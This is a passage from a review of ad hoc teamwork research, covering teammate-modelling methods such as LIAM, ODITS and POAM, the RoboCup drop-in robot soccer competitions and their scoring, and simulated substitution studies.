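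$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} L_t \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2}{T}} \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \log \frac{1}{p_t(k^*)} \;+\; \sqrt{\frac{T}{2}}\, \frac{R_{\max}^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

If the learner's belief in the correct model stays above some fixed level, both terms grow only with $\sqrt{T}$, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. The bound is too loose to be useful for short games. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.95$, the last term alone is 2,000 over 50 steps, while the total loss cannot exceed 1,000. If the learner gives the correct model zero probability, the first term is infinite and the bound places no limit on the loss.

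ATPO's tables also limit the size of the problem. The largest domain had 4,831 states, and solving one of its models took almost 12 hours on average. For *RecBayes*, Ribeiro and colleagues replaced the hand-written models with recorded experience. The learner first plays with each known team and records its own observations, actions and rewards. A recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from step to step, then learns to label the recordings with the right team and task. During play, the network's output replaces $p_t(k)$. The method worked in grid games with up to 970,200 states, again only with teams the learner already knew.

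### Learning a description of the teammate

A learner that uses a list of types can describe a teammate only as one of those types or a mixture of them. An alternative is to train a neural network to summarise the teammate's behaviour in a short vector of numbers and make the learner's policy depend on that vector.

Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this with LIAM, or Local Information Agent Modelling. An encoder $f_w$ turns the learner's own observations and past actions into a vector $z_t = f_w(o_{1:t}, a_{1:t-1})$. During training, a decoder tries to reconstruct from $z_t$ what the other agents observed, $o_t^-$, and what they did, $a_t^-$. The two networks learn together by minimising

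$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\Big[\big(f^{o}(z_t) - o_t^-\big)^2 - \log f^{\pi}(a_t^- \mid z_t)\Big],$$

where $H$ is the length of the episode, $f^o$ predicts the observations and $f^\pi$ gives the probability of each action. The first term penalises errors about what the others saw, and the second penalises surprise at what they did. After training, the decoder is no longer needed, and the learner uses only its own history.

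In one of the test games, two agents must each go to the landmark of their own colour, but each can see only the other's colour, so they have to exchange messages. Different teammates use different messages for the same colour. In one recorded episode, the learner started without knowing its colour, wrongly concluded by step 7 that it was blue, and headed for the blue landmark. It kept trying messages and watching how its partner reacted, and after step 10 it turned towards the correct landmark, which was red. Across episodes, the decoder identified the learner's colour and the teammate's action more than 90% of the time after ten steps.

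Papoudakis and colleagues compared LIAM with an agent that had a memory but no explicit model of others, and with one that saw the others' observations and actions even during play. In all three test games, LIAM's returns were closer to those of the second agent. One game was competitive, with the learner as prey. LIAM also beat a network trained to identify which of the ten fixed policies it faced, and its lead in the colour game grew when there were 100 policies. Identifying a teammate's policy is less useful than estimating what the teammate sees and is about to do. LIAM requires that the other agents' actions affect what the learner observes. Otherwise, the vector describes only an average teammate.

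In *Online Ad Hoc Teamwork under Partial Observability*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) introduced ODITS (Online Adaptation via Inferred Teamwork Situations), which trains two encoders. The first compresses the full state and the teammates' actions into a description called a "teamwork situation", which in one of their games was a single number. Training favours descriptions that help predict the team's future reward. The second encoder receives only the learner's current and previous observations, its last action and the last reward, and learns to produce a matching description. During play, the learner uses only the second encoder, so unlike ATPO it needs a reward signal throughout the match.

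Gu and colleagues tested ODITS in a prey-catching game and in Save the City, where agents construct buildings and put out fires. For each of three team sizes per game, they trained 60 candidate policies with five algorithms and picked 15 that behaved differently, eight as training teammates and seven as test teammates. ODITS caught more prey and completed more buildings than three type-based methods in all six settings. The comparison favours ODITS, because those methods were designed for a full view but received only local observations. Replacing the inferred description with a fixed random vector lowered ODITS's scores, which is better evidence that the learner was using what it inferred.

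| Method | What it needs beforehand | What the learner uses in play | Teammates in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATPO | a full model of each task and team | own observations and actions | teams in the library |
| RecBayes | own observations, actions and rewards with each labelled team | own observations and actions | the same known teams |
| LIAM | rewards, and everyone's observations and actions | own observations and actions | the same policies as in training |
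| ODITS | the full state, teammates' actions and rewards | own observations and actions, and the last reward | unseen policies from the same algorithms |

More recent comparisons are less favourable to explicit models of teammates. *JaxAHT* compares LIAM, a related method called MeLIBA, and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with no teammate model. All three were tuned under equal training budgets and tested with unseen teammates. They performed about equally in two food-gathering games, but in Mini Hanabi, a reduced version of the card game, both modelling methods did much worse than PPO. MeLIBA was clearly better only in Overcooked, where partners have to take complementary roles such as fetching onions and delivering dishes.

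A separate objective for modelling teammates helped in this version of Overcooked, where each agent sees the whole kitchen, but not in Hanabi, where agents cannot see their own cards. The researchers suggest that an agent with a memory learns to model its teammates without this objective when the task demands it, and that the objective can then interfere with learning to score.

*PADiff* (Chan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary reinforcement learning has a different weakness, because maximising a single average return often leaves the learner with one dominant way of cooperating. Its policy is a diffusion model, which generates actions by gradually removing noise. The policy is meant to preserve several ways of cooperating and choose among them using predictions about the teammates.

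### When the teammate is not in the library

All these methods depend on the true teammate resembling something in the library or the training population, which is a weak premise when the problem is defined by unknown teammates. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) observes that the teammates in most studies are simple hand-written rules or frozen learned policies that differ in style but are otherwise alike.

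When a teammate's true type is missing from the agent's list, the best response to the listed type that best fits the evidence can be entirely wrong. Gu and colleagues show this with a small game in which two agents share a grid with two coins of each of three colours. The teammate wants two of the colours, and the team earns 100 for each coin of those colours and loses 200 for each coin of the third. One training teammate collects green coins and then blue ones, while a test teammate collects green and then red.

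A type-based learner sees the test teammate go for green, concludes that it is the green-and-blue type and starts collecting blue coins at a loss of 200 each. The test teammate and the green-and-blue type behave alike until the green coins run out, so the learner cannot tell them apart before then. ODITS did better because it had learned to collect whatever colour its teammate was currently collecting. That rule works for any pair of colours, but Gu and colleagues designed the game to reward imitation. The rule would fail with a teammate who needed the learner to do the opposite job.

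In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in OvercookedV2, where each agent sees only a small part of the kitchen. They trained sequence models, the kind of network behind large language models, on about 150 million steps of play with 80 learned teammates. One method, Algorithm Distillation, imitates the recorded progress of agents that improved with practice. Another, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, learns to predict an expert's next action. Both should adapt to a new teammate using only the history of their play together. The test teammates followed four families of hand-written rules that had not appeared in training.

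Neither method adapted, and scores stayed flat over repeated episodes with the same teammate. In familiar kitchens, Algorithm Distillation averaged 8.1 points and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer averaged 7.4, the same as an agent acting at random. In one kitchen, with the least capable family of teammates, the two methods scored −18.0 and −23.4, worse than the 0 scored by random actions. Larger networks and longer histories did not help.

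The averages need careful interpretation because in four of the six kitchens, a random partner scored between 35 and 40 with the most capable family of teammates. Those teammates did nearly all the work themselves, which left little for a better partner to add.

Jing and colleagues also showed the models their teammates' actions. In the kitchen with the worst scores, the average rose from −7.9 to −3.6 for one method and from −15.9 to −11.8 for the other, but both stayed below random play. Elsewhere the effect was mixed. They conclude that missing information is not the main cause of the failure. The test shows that seeing the actions was not enough, but missing information could still be the main cause, because the models did not know what their teammates had seen.

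The usual remedy is to train with more varied teammates, as Fictitious Co-Play does by including partners from several stages of training. Other methods search for variety directly, for instance by rewarding teammates that play well with their own partners and badly with everyone else's. This can produce teammates that deliberately play badly when they detect a stranger, which CoMeDi tries to prevent. ROTATE alternates between creating competent teammates that the learner handles poorly and training the learner to work with them. In the *JaxAHT* comparison, Fictitious Co-Play, CoMeDi and ROTATE were the strongest overall, but none was best on every task. Fictitious Co-Play did surprisingly well, given that later methods were designed to fix its lack of variety. The researchers suspect that earlier comparisons controlled less carefully for computing budgets.

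### When the teammate changes

A teammate may also switch types. *Shapley Machine* (2025) distinguishes formal models in which teammates change type only between episodes from those in which they can change within one. Changes within an episode are difficult for the ordinary Bayesian update because it never discounts old evidence. Suppose there are two types and each action multiplies the odds by nine in favour of one of them. After 20 actions favouring the first type, the learner needs 20 favouring the second just to become undecided.

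One remedy is to let beliefs decay. Before each update, the learner moves a small share $\lambda$ of its belief back to an even spread over the $K$ types:

$$\tilde p_t(k) = (1-\lambda)\, p_t(k) + \frac{\lambda}{K}.$$

With two types and $\lambda = 0.02$, each type has a probability of at least 1% before each observation. After the same 20 actions, three contrary ones make the second type about 90% likely. But a few unusual actions can also mislead the learner about a teammate who has not changed. Decay does not help when the teammate's type is missing from the list, since it only spreads belief over the listed types.

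Another remedy is to detect when a teammate switches type. ConvCPD, which Gu and colleagues compared with ODITS, trains a network to recognise these switches. With eight known types, the network has to distinguish 57 cases: 56 possible switches and no switch. It too covers only switches between known types.

ODITS makes a new estimate of the teamwork situation from the latest step alone, so it has no accumulated belief about a teammate's type to undo. Gu and colleagues give changing teammates as a reason for this design, but in their main experiments each team kept one policy for a whole episode. Those results therefore do not show how well ODITS handles teammates that switch policy during an episode.

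### Several learners in one team

In N-agent ad hoc teamwork, the designer controls several members of a mixed team. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, Durugkar and colleagues, 2024) uses a small game to show why the obvious approach of copying a single learner's policy into each controlled member can fail.

Three agents each pick 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one of them picks 1. Uncontrolled agents pick 1 with probability 1/3. A single learner among two such agents wins with probability 4/9 whatever it does, so training gives it no reason to prefer one choice. If two learners use copies of the same policy, picking 1 with probability $p$, the team wins with probability

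$$\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 2p(1-p) + \tfrac{1}{3}(1-p)^2,$$

which is at most 4/9, at $p = 1/3$. If the designer instead has one learner always pick 0 and the other always pick 1, the team wins whenever the third agent picks 0, which happens with probability 2/3. Learners from the same designer can divide the work in advance, even though their teammates are strangers.

Wang and colleagues' method, POAM, extends LIAM to this setting. Each learner uses its own history to predict what all the other agents observe and do, and the learners train together in teams of varying composition. Wang and colleagues tested POAM in a prey-catching game and four battles in the video game StarCraft II, with teammates trained by five standard algorithms. In the prey-catching game, the predictions grew more accurate during an episode as the learners gathered evidence.

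Returns fell for both POAM and a version without the teammate model when they played with teammates from new training runs of the same five algorithms. POAM kept a significant lead over that version in three of the five tasks and a smaller lead in the other two. Changing only the random seed therefore made teammates harder to work with, although modelling them helped.

*An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (November 2026) still names the unknown types and varying number of teammates as the main challenges of this setting. *PACT* (2025) adds the challenge that the uncontrolled teammates may come from several groups that have never met. The learners then cannot treat the rest of the team as a single type. A library of ten known groups, for example, would need 45 more entries just to cover every pair of different groups.

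## The RoboCup drop-in competitions with physical robots

RoboCup, an annual international robotics competition that began in 1997, has several soccer leagues. In the Standard Platform League, every team had to use the same unmodified humanoid robot, the NAO, so the teams competed on software alone. From 2013 the league also ran drop-in matches. Genter and colleagues, who helped organise the first three events, believe those events together were the largest ad hoc teamwork experiment with robots up to that time.

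The three events had 56 entries from 30 organisations. Their 38 games lasted 510 minutes in total, or at most about 85 robot hours with ten robots in each game. The actual figure is lower because some robots missed games, including two entrants in 2015 that missed every game.

| | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 6 | 23 | 27 |
| Games | 4 | 15 | 19 |
| Different teammates per robot | 4–5 | 18–22 | 21–26 |

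The 2013 event was optional and came at short notice, so many teams had no time to adapt their software. In 2014 and 2015, every team in the league had to enter, and a very good or very bad result could affect a team's qualification for the following year.

To its own programmers, each robot was a learner and the other robots were unfamiliar teammates. All the programmers knew that their robots would play with unfamiliar robots, as in zero-shot coordination, but they had agreed only on a message format, not on a way of producing policies.

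### The rules

Drop-in matches mostly followed the league's normal rules. Two sides of five robots each played on a nine-by-six-metre field, and people could send them only the referee's signals, such as that a goal had been scored.

The main change was that the first robot to enter its own penalty area became the goalkeeper, whereas normal teams name one before the match. The goalkeeper could then handle the ball in that area and push other robots while defending. No robot had to become the goalkeeper, and several could believe they were the goalkeeper at the same time. In 2013, referees kept removing the extra robots from the field as illegal defenders. From 2014, they let more than one robot stay in the area.

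The organisers announced the line-ups between half an hour and several hours before each match. They told the teams not to coordinate beforehand and had no reason to suspect that any did. In 2013 a side could include two robots from the same team, because only six teams entered. From 2014, all ten robots in a match came from different teams. The 2014 schedule of 15 games could not pair every robot with every other, which would have taken 27 games.

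### What a robot could see and what its teammates sent

A NAO's camera covers only a small fraction of the field at a time, and its low resolution makes distant robots hard to identify. The robots also look alike, and no team had software that read the numbers on their jerseys. Robots therefore had to rely on radio messages for most information about their teammates.

*The RoboCup 2014 SPL Drop-in Player Competition*, by Genter, Laue and Stone, reports that in 2014 each robot could broadcast up to five messages a second to its teammates. A message gave the robot's position and direction, the ball's position and velocity, and the places the robot was walking and shooting to. It also indicated whether the robot intended to keep goal, defend or play the ball, was lost, or had no particular intention. The robots could announce these intentions but could not negotiate, and teammates could ignore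 them. In 2015 the organisers added fields for the robot's average walking speed, its longest kick and the roles it suggested for its teammates.

Accurate messages would have given each robot much of what its teammates could see, but some robots sent nothing, others left fields empty, and others sent wrong information because they misjudged their own position, mistook another object for the ball or misused the format. Messages were compulsory in 2014, but nobody checked them. In 2015 a robot could play only if a monitoring program confirmed that it filled in the required fields and sent at least 20 messages a minute, though the program could not check whether the contents were true.

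Errors in a robot's own position were especially harmful because most of the other fields depended on it. Each robot reported the ball's position relative to itself, so a teammate had to convert this into a position on the field:

$$b = p + R(\varphi)\, r.$$

Here $p$ is the sender's reported position, $\varphi$ is the direction it believes it is facing, $r$ is the ball's position relative to the sender, and $R(\varphi)$ is a rotation by that angle. If the sender's estimate of its direction is off by 20 degrees and the ball is three metres away, the ball's calculated position is off by about one metre. If the sender has confused the two ends of the field, which look the same, the ball's calculated position is in the wrong half. Many robots had more trouble locating themselves after the league introduced white goals in 2015.

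### B-Human's test of trust

The rules did not allow a team to tell its robot in advance which teammates would be reliable, so the robot had to find out during the match. B-Human, the team from Bremen, used the ball as a check:

1. The B-Human robot estimates where the ball is from its own camera.
2. It compares this estimate with the ball position that each teammate reports.
3. If the two positions agree several times within a certain period, it treats that teammate as trustworthy.
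4. From then on, it takes the teammate's position and intention into account when choosing its actions.

When two robots agree about where the ball is on the field, both have probably located themselves correctly too, so comparing ball positions checks several parts of the message at once. Requiring several matches guards against chance agreement, but it helps less when the ball is still, because a sender may repeat the same false report.

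The comparison is possible only when both robots have seen the ball, which is when a teammate's report is least needed. The B-Human robot benefits later, when it has lost sight of the ball and can use reports from teammates that passed the test. A reliable teammate that has been looking elsewhere cannot be tested, and a B-Human robot that is wrong about its own position will reject accurate reports. The test is also of little use for predicting whether a teammate will do what it announces. Another team, Northern Bites, wrote a check of whether teammates could carry out their announced roles, but did not use it in the 2014 competition.

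This inference is more modest than the Bayesian updates over types in the previous section, because B-Human's robot estimates whether a teammate's reports are reliable without trying to identify the teammate's policy. Most teams that made such checks either accepted or rejected everything a teammate sent. Genter and colleagues recommend giving doubtful reports less weight instead of ignoring them.

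They had expected teams to apply some published ad hoc teamwork methods directly, but found a large gap between theory and practice. A drop-in robot started with no information about its particular teammates and had no separate learning phase, so it could learn only from limited and noisy observations during the match.

### What the teams programmed their robots to do

After the 2014 and 2015 events, the organisers asked every team for a paragraph about its strategy. Replies came from 17 of 23 teams in 2014 and 23 of 27 in 2015. The table shows how many teams handled incoming messages in each way.

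| Use of teammates' messages | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Used them, or mentioned no problem with them | 9 | 9 |
| Wrote a check of their reliability | 2 | 3 |
| Discarded most of them | 3 | – |
| Used none | 3 | 7 |
| Did not describe their use | – | 4 |

Genter and colleagues conclude that communication and trust in teammates both increased in 2015. The robots did send more complete messages, because they could not play otherwise. But the replies give little evidence that teams trusted the messages more, since the number of teams that used none of them rose from three to seven. The two years are not fully comparable, because the first row for 2014 includes teams that did not mention the subject.

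Most robots in 2014 went to the ball if they were close to it or if no teammate was going for it, and otherwise took a supporting position. Many teams used the same strategy in their normal games. Some teams that ignored messages instead had their robot wait for the ball at a fixed spot, such as one in their own half. This kept it from colliding with teammates and losing points.

The 2015 replies fall into four groups. Eight teams wrote special drop-in behaviour that let the robot switch between roles, and seven used their normal software with small changes. Five had the robot find the ball and kick it towards the goal regardless of its teammates, and three kept the robot in its own half. The teams with special behaviour generally did better, and most of the defensive robots did not defend effectively. However, NTU RoboPAL from Taiwan came fifth with a robot that used no messages and only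 looked for the ball and kicked it.

In 2014, few teams wanted their robots to keep goal, partly because they thought the judges would give a goalkeeper low marks. In 2015, after a change in the scoring, six teams reported that their robots would take the role. B-Human avoided the role because it expected its robot to contribute more elsewhere. Robots rarely tried to pass to each other in any of the three years.

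### How the organisers scored teamwork

All five robots on a side share its result, even if one did nothing. In 2014, the robot of the Mexican team UTH-CAR was inactive or absent for most of its games, yet it had the same average goal difference as two robots that judges rated far higher (Genter, Laue and Stone, *Benchmarking Robot Cooperation without Pre-Coordination in the RoboCup Standard Platform League*). The organisers therefore combined results with marks from human judges, using a formula that they changed every year. The judges were to reward good teamwork even in a robot that walked or kicked badly.

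In 2013, three judges gave each robot a mark from 0 to 10. The organisers multiplied the average goal differences by a constant that made the best one 10, then added each robot's result to its average mark from the judges. They wanted both to count equally, but the scaled goal differences ranged from −11.03 to 10, while the judges' averages ranged only from 3.38 to 6.67. The goal scores were spread about six times as widely, so they had much more influence on the final order.

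In 2014, six judges scored each match using a list of criteria. A robot earned up to 4 points for a useful pass and lost 2 for pushing a teammate. It also received between −10 and 10 points for its participation in each half. The organisers added the participation score after trials at local competitions, where robots that mostly stood and watched had received better marks than active ones, which sometimes bumped into teammates or took the ball from them.

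A robot that never left the sideline received −20 for that half. The organisers then rescaled both parts of the score from 0 for the lowest robot to 100 for the highest. UTH-CAR's robot had the lowest average from the judges, −15.6, which became 0. This left the other robots' scores bunched near the top, with 16 of the 23 robots above 70 points, and weakened the judges' influence on the final ranking.

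One robot's absence could therefore change how the others ranked. The Australian team rUNSWift, champion of the main competition, came second with the judges but ninth overall. Recalculating the published scores without UTH-CAR moves rUNSWift up to fifth, ahead of Berlin United.

In 2015, a win earned 2 points, a draw 1 and a loss 0, which reduced the effect of lopsided games. Absence was penalized by 2 points. Four judges scored teamwork, positioning and participation, and a fifth supervised them. The judges' scores were now worth up to 200 points and game results up to 100, and negative averages no longer set the bottom of either scale.

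Genter and colleagues think the judges still had more influence than intended. They point out that B-Human came second with half the winner's result points, and that the German team HULKs came sixth despite the second-best results. But a formula that gives judges double weight will tend to produce such cases. Among the 24 robots with a positive total, the standard deviation of the judges' points was about 1.4 times that of the result points. By that measure, the judges had less influence than the organisers intended.

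### How much the rankings reveal

Two sets of correlations could show whether the event measured something other than ordinary soccer skill. The first compares each team's drop-in rank with its rank in the main competition, where it played with its own robots. The second compares the judges' ranking with the ranking by goals or results. A correlation of 1 means two rankings have the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated. The ranges in brackets are approximate 95% confidence intervals, calculated here with the standard Fisher formula from the number of teams.

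| Year | Drop-in and main competition | Judges and results |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 0.73 (−0.20 to 0.97), 6 teams | 0.83 (0.05 to 0.98), 6 teams |
| 2014 | 0.30 (−0.16 to 0.66), 20 teams | 0.36 (−0.06 to 0.67), 23 teams |
| 2015 | 0.36 (−0.12 to 0.70), 19 teams | 0.51 (0.14 to 0.76), 24 teams |

With only six teams, the first figure of 0.73 could easily be due to chance, and Genter and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from it. The fall to 0.30 is therefore not strong evidence that drop-in play became a separate skill once more teams took part. The two later figures suggest a weak link between being good at team soccer and playing well with unfamiliar teammates, though each is also compatible with no link.

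Genter and colleagues interpret the weak agreement between judges and results in 2014 as a sign that the judges captured a distinct quality. But both measures were noisy, so they would agree only weakly even if they measured exactly the same quality. Each robot had only six scheduled games that year, with different teammates and opponents, and each result depended on ten robots. The judges varied from game to game, and some had little time to learn the criteria. Genter and colleagues call the marks a loose approximation of a robot's ability as a teammate. Comparing the marks that different judges gave the same robot in the same half would help to separate these explanations.

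Individual cases are hard to interpret for the same reason. In 2014 the Chilean team UChile came fourth in the main competition and second to last in the drop-in event. Genter and colleagues cite this result as evidence that good basic skills and normal game software are not enough. But UChile also failed to field an active robot in some of its drop-in games, a problem unrelated to adapting to strangers. In 2015 it came fourth in the main competition again and seventh in the drop-in event.

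rUNSWift, which played as UNSW Australia in 2015, won the main competition in both years and came ninth in the drop-in event in both. The judges placed its robot second and then fifth, but the sides it joined did poorly. Its robot may have done little to help a weak side, or it may have had unlucky draws.

There is better evidence that the rankings were not just noise. B-Human, HTWK from Leipzig, Nao Devils from Dortmund and Berlin United finished in the top five in both 2014 and 2015. Random rankings would very rarely produce four repeats. It is unclear from these results whether the four teams cooperated better, had better basic skills or put more work into the event.

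Genter and colleagues suggest practice as one of several reasons for the top four teams' success. All four had played drop-in games under realistic conditions at the RoboCup German Open a few months before each event, and in 2015 they took the first four places there. This explanation is plausible, but teams that enter more competitions may also have more time and people.

They also suggest that the best teams of 2014 had learned not to cooperate with unreliable teammates. Eight teams that year reported not accepting all messages. Four of them finished first, second, third and fifth, but the other four finished 11th, 14th, 17th and 19th. In 2015, the three teams that checked their teammates' reliability came second, third and tenth. Caution about messages may have helped, but it clearly wasn't enough to ensure a high ranking.

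### The All-Star games

After the 2014 and 2015 events, the five best drop-in robots played together against the champion of the main competition. The organisers wanted an All-Star team of robots that had rarely played together to perform about as well as a team whose robots shared the same software.

In 2014 the All-Stars lost 4–2 to rUNSWift, a respectable result against a team that had scored 42 goals and conceded only one in its seven games in the main competition. In 2015 the All-Stars lost 5–0 to the same opponent, and the organisers thought they played poorly as a team. Several robots went for the ball at once, and none stayed consistently in attack or defence.

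Genter and colleagues suggest that programmers had made the robots wary of bad teammates, so the robots could not adapt to good ones. This is reasonable, because a robot that expects its teammates to leave the ball alone will go for it itself, and five such robots will get in one another's way, but it does not explain the decline well. The four teams that played in both All-Star games all relied on messages in 2015, while Nao Devils and Berlin United had not in 2014, when the result was better. There was also only one game each year, so the difference between two goals and none may be chance.

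The competitions provide good evidence about the obstacles robots face in drop-in teams, such as false messages and teammates that ignore everyone else. They provide much weaker evidence about which strategy works best. The evaluation that Stone and colleagues proposed requires replacing a single robot while keeping the other nine the same. No one did this at the competitions, and a RoboCup event is too short for the number of games it would take. Such comparisons are far easier to run in simulation.

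### What became of the event after 2015

The drop-in competition ran once more in the Standard Platform League, in 2016. Entry was voluntary again, but almost all the teams applied. In its 2017 rule book, RoboCup dropped the event and introduced a mixed team tournament for four teams, each made up of two normal teams. Teams had to declare their partners when they applied. The organisers hoped that later tournaments could change the pairings during play, once the teams had developed ways for their software to work together.

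This removed the main difficulty of ad hoc teamwork, because the partners could plan and practise together for months. In *B-Human 2017*, Röfer, Laue and colleagues describe how B-Human prepared with the HULKs, whose university in Hamburg was about an hour away. Each team kept its own software, but they agreed on a strategy for six robots and on a communication protocol that contained more than the league's standard message.

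Every robot suggested roles for the whole team, but all of them followed the suggestion of the lowest-numbered robot that was still in play and in contact. The two teams gave B-Human's robots the lowest numbers so that role assignment would seldom switch between their slightly different programs. Each robot also broadcast its position, its head angle and the obstacles it saw. B-Human's robots could use this information to work out which parts of the field a HULKs robot was watching, and they searched elsewhere for a lost ball.

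The combined team, the B-HULKs, won all four of its matches, the last on penalties. Röfer and colleagues credit this partly to reliable walking, ball recognition and self-location in both teams. Self-location had been a common weakness in the drop-in games, and its reliability here probably mattered as much as the protocol.

The RoboCup Standard Platform League announced another mixed team competition in its *Call for Applications for Participation* for 2018. The league ended after RoboCup 2025, according to DFKI (2025), the German research centre that runs the B-Human team with the University of Bremen. The reasons included the insolvency of the NAO's manufacturer and the robot's outdated hardware (TU Dortmund, 2025).

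Drop-in games continued in the separate RoboCup Humanoid League, which held them in 2025 for two sizes of robot. Boosted HTWK won among the smaller robots and CAU Mountain&Sea among the larger ones, according to the league's *Schedule and Results RC-HL 2025* (2025). Prearranged partnerships also continued. At a regional event in Beijing in August 2025, a joint team of HTWK Robots and Nao Devils came second in the five-a-side tournament (RoboCup Asia-Pacific, 2025).

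In 2026 the two leagues merged into the Humanoid Soccer League. The call for entries, RoboCup's *Humanoid Soccer League* (2026), encouraged joint teams, but their members had to apply together months in advance. The league's *Results 2026* (2026) lists tournaments in three size divisions, consolation cups for the two smaller ones and a research challenge, but no drop-in or mixed team event.

The new league could still stage drop-in matches with identical robots, since all 16 teams in its Middle Division used the Booster K1 in 2026. DFKI (2026) describes this robot as much larger and faster than the NAO. However, teams may be able to send fewer messages than before. The RoboCup Humanoid Soccer League's *HSL Rules Draft Update* (2026) allows each team 12,000 messages per game, whereas five robots each sending five messages a second, the limit in 2014, could have sent 30,000 in 20 minutes.

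## Replacing one player in simulated soccer

In a simulator, researchers can replay a soccer match thousands of times and change only one player, which nobody did at the NAO competitions. RoboCup's simulation leagues suit this well because teams release their programs after the event and anyone can run them.

"Drop-in soccer" can refer to a match among strangers, like those with the NAOs, or to substitution, in which a learner takes the place of one member of a team. Mirsky and colleagues describe substitution as the typical test.

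When all the players are strangers to one another, each player's results show how well it does with teammates that were also programmed to play with strangers. The results also depend on individual skill, chance in the team assignments and how well the other players adapt, since a careful teammate can make a clumsy one look good.

In the substitution design, researchers replace one player with each of several candidates in turn and compare the team's results. The other players come from one developer, who usually wrote them to play with each other. Because these teammates stay the same, any reliable difference in results comes from the candidates. Unless the candidates share the same basic skills, the difference could be due to a harder shot rather than better cooperation.

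### The 2013 simulation challenges

*The RoboCup 2013 Drop-In Player Challenges* (MacAlpine, Genter and colleagues, 2014) reports on matches between mixed teams in two simulation leagues. In the 2D league, players move on a flat field and receive the positions of the ball and other players from the simulator, so they need no software for walking or vision. The 3D league simulates NAO robots, which receive noisy measurements of objects within a 120-degree field of view.

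| | 2D | 3D |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants | 9 | 10 |
| Players on each side | 7: two from each of three entrants, and a standard goalkeeper | 10: two from each of five entrants, with no goalkeeper |
| Official games | 7 | 4 |
| Official games per entrant | 4–5 | 4 |
| Possible line-ups | 840 | 126 |
| Games in the later rerun | 4,200 | 630 |

Each player had one familiar teammate. The organisers of the 2D competition reduced the sides from eleven players to seven because most entrants had built on the same public program, agent2d. Its default formations for eleven players would have given unfamiliar teammates a shared arrangement in advance.

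An entrant's score was its average goal difference because there were no human judges. After the event, MacAlpine and colleagues ran the released programs five times in every possible line-up. The table gives the 2D results, with standard errors for the rerun.

| 2D entrant | Official average | Official rank | Rerun average | Rerun rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCPerspolis | 2.40 | 1 | 3.03 ± 0.14 | 1 |
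| Yushan | 2.25 | 2 | 2.58 ± 0.14 | 2 |
| ITAndroids | 2.00 | 3 | 1.38 ± 0.15 | 5 |
| Axiom | 1.20 | 4 | 1.32 ± 0.15 | 6 |
| UT Austin Villa | 0.25 | 5 | 1.66 ± 0.15 | 4 |
| HfutEngine | −0.20 | 6 | −2.08 ± 0.15 | 7 |
| WrightEagle | −1.60 | 7 | −6.22 ± 0.13 | 9 |
| FCPortugal | −2.20 | 8 | −3.38 ± 0.15 | 8 |
| AUTMasterminds | −2.80 | 9 | 1.71 ± 0.15 | 3 |

The rank correlation between the official and rerun orders is 0.58 in 2D and 0.54 in 3D. Most of the disagreement in 2D comes from AUTMasterminds, which rose from last to third; without it, the correlation is 0.90. In 3D, the official winner, BoldHearts, fell to fourth, and the researchers' own team, UT Austin Villa, rose from a tie for seventh to second.

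The reruns used different computers, and some programs may have behaved differently on them. WrightEagle had the best result of the nine in the main 2D competition, but its players often stood still in the rerun. FCPortugal and HfutEngine often crashed and left their sides short of players. According to the longer account by MacAlpine and colleagues, a missing player did less harm than one who stood still, because teammates kept passing to the motionless player and losing the ball.

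### One score for the whole side

All the players on a side receive the same goal difference from a match. Suppose player A always contributes 3 goals to their side's total, B 2, C 1 and D none. If A and B play against C and D, the goal difference is (3 + 2) − (1 + 0) = 4, so A and B both receive +4 even though A contributed more.

Changing the partners separates them:

| Match | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
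| A and B against C and D | +4 | +4 | −4 | −4 |
| A and C against B and D | +2 | −2 | +2 | −2 |
| A and D against B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | +2 | +0.67 | −0.67 | −2 |

The averages put the players in the right order and space them evenly, which matches the even spacing of their contributions. This works because every player plays with each of the others once and against each of them twice.

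Now suppose A and B get in each other's way when they play together, which lowers their goal difference from +4 to +1. The averages become +1 for A, −0.33 for B, +0.33 for C and −1 for D. C now ranks above B, though only the result of A and B's match has changed. The averages alone do not show whether B is a weak player or only a bad partner for A.

### How many games are enough

The official challenges had far too few games to rank the entrants reliably. In the 3D rerun, an entrant's average over 630 games had a standard error of about 0.07 goals. With the same game-to-game variation, an average over four games has a standard error of about 0.85 goals, while the best and worst entrants' averages in the rerun differed by only two goals. In the 2D rerun, each entrant appeared in two-thirds of the line-ups, or 2,800 games. The corresponding standard error for five games is about 3.5 goals.

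Organisers of the 2014 drop-in challenge in the 3D league tested how many games they needed. Genter and colleagues report that average goal differences settled only after about half of the possible team pairings had played. For ten entrants split into teams of five, this would be 63 of the 126 pairings, compared with the four used in 2013.

In *Evaluating Ad Hoc Teamwork Performance in Drop-In Player Challenges*, MacAlpine and Stone (2017) played ten test agents through all 126 pairings, ten times each, and compared the results with those from the first 63 pairings. The averages from half the pairings were within 0.05 goals of the full averages, but three pairs of adjacent agents swapped places in the ranking. With another ten agents, the averages differed by at most about 0.10 goals and two pairs swapped places. Two separate samples would probably agree less closely, because the half sample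 here was part of the full one.

Precision depends mostly on the number of games and how much their results vary, so a large field doesn't need to play half its possible pairings. Fifteen entrants can form 378,378 pairings of five against five. For a field of this size, MacAlpine and Stone played 1,000 games and used a linear model to predict the rest. The model gives each agent a strength and adds a term for each pair of teammates and each pair of opponents, which makes 100 terms for ten agents. In the two tests with half the pairings, adding the model's predictions reduced the mean squared error by 50% and 71%.

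### Separating skill from teamwork

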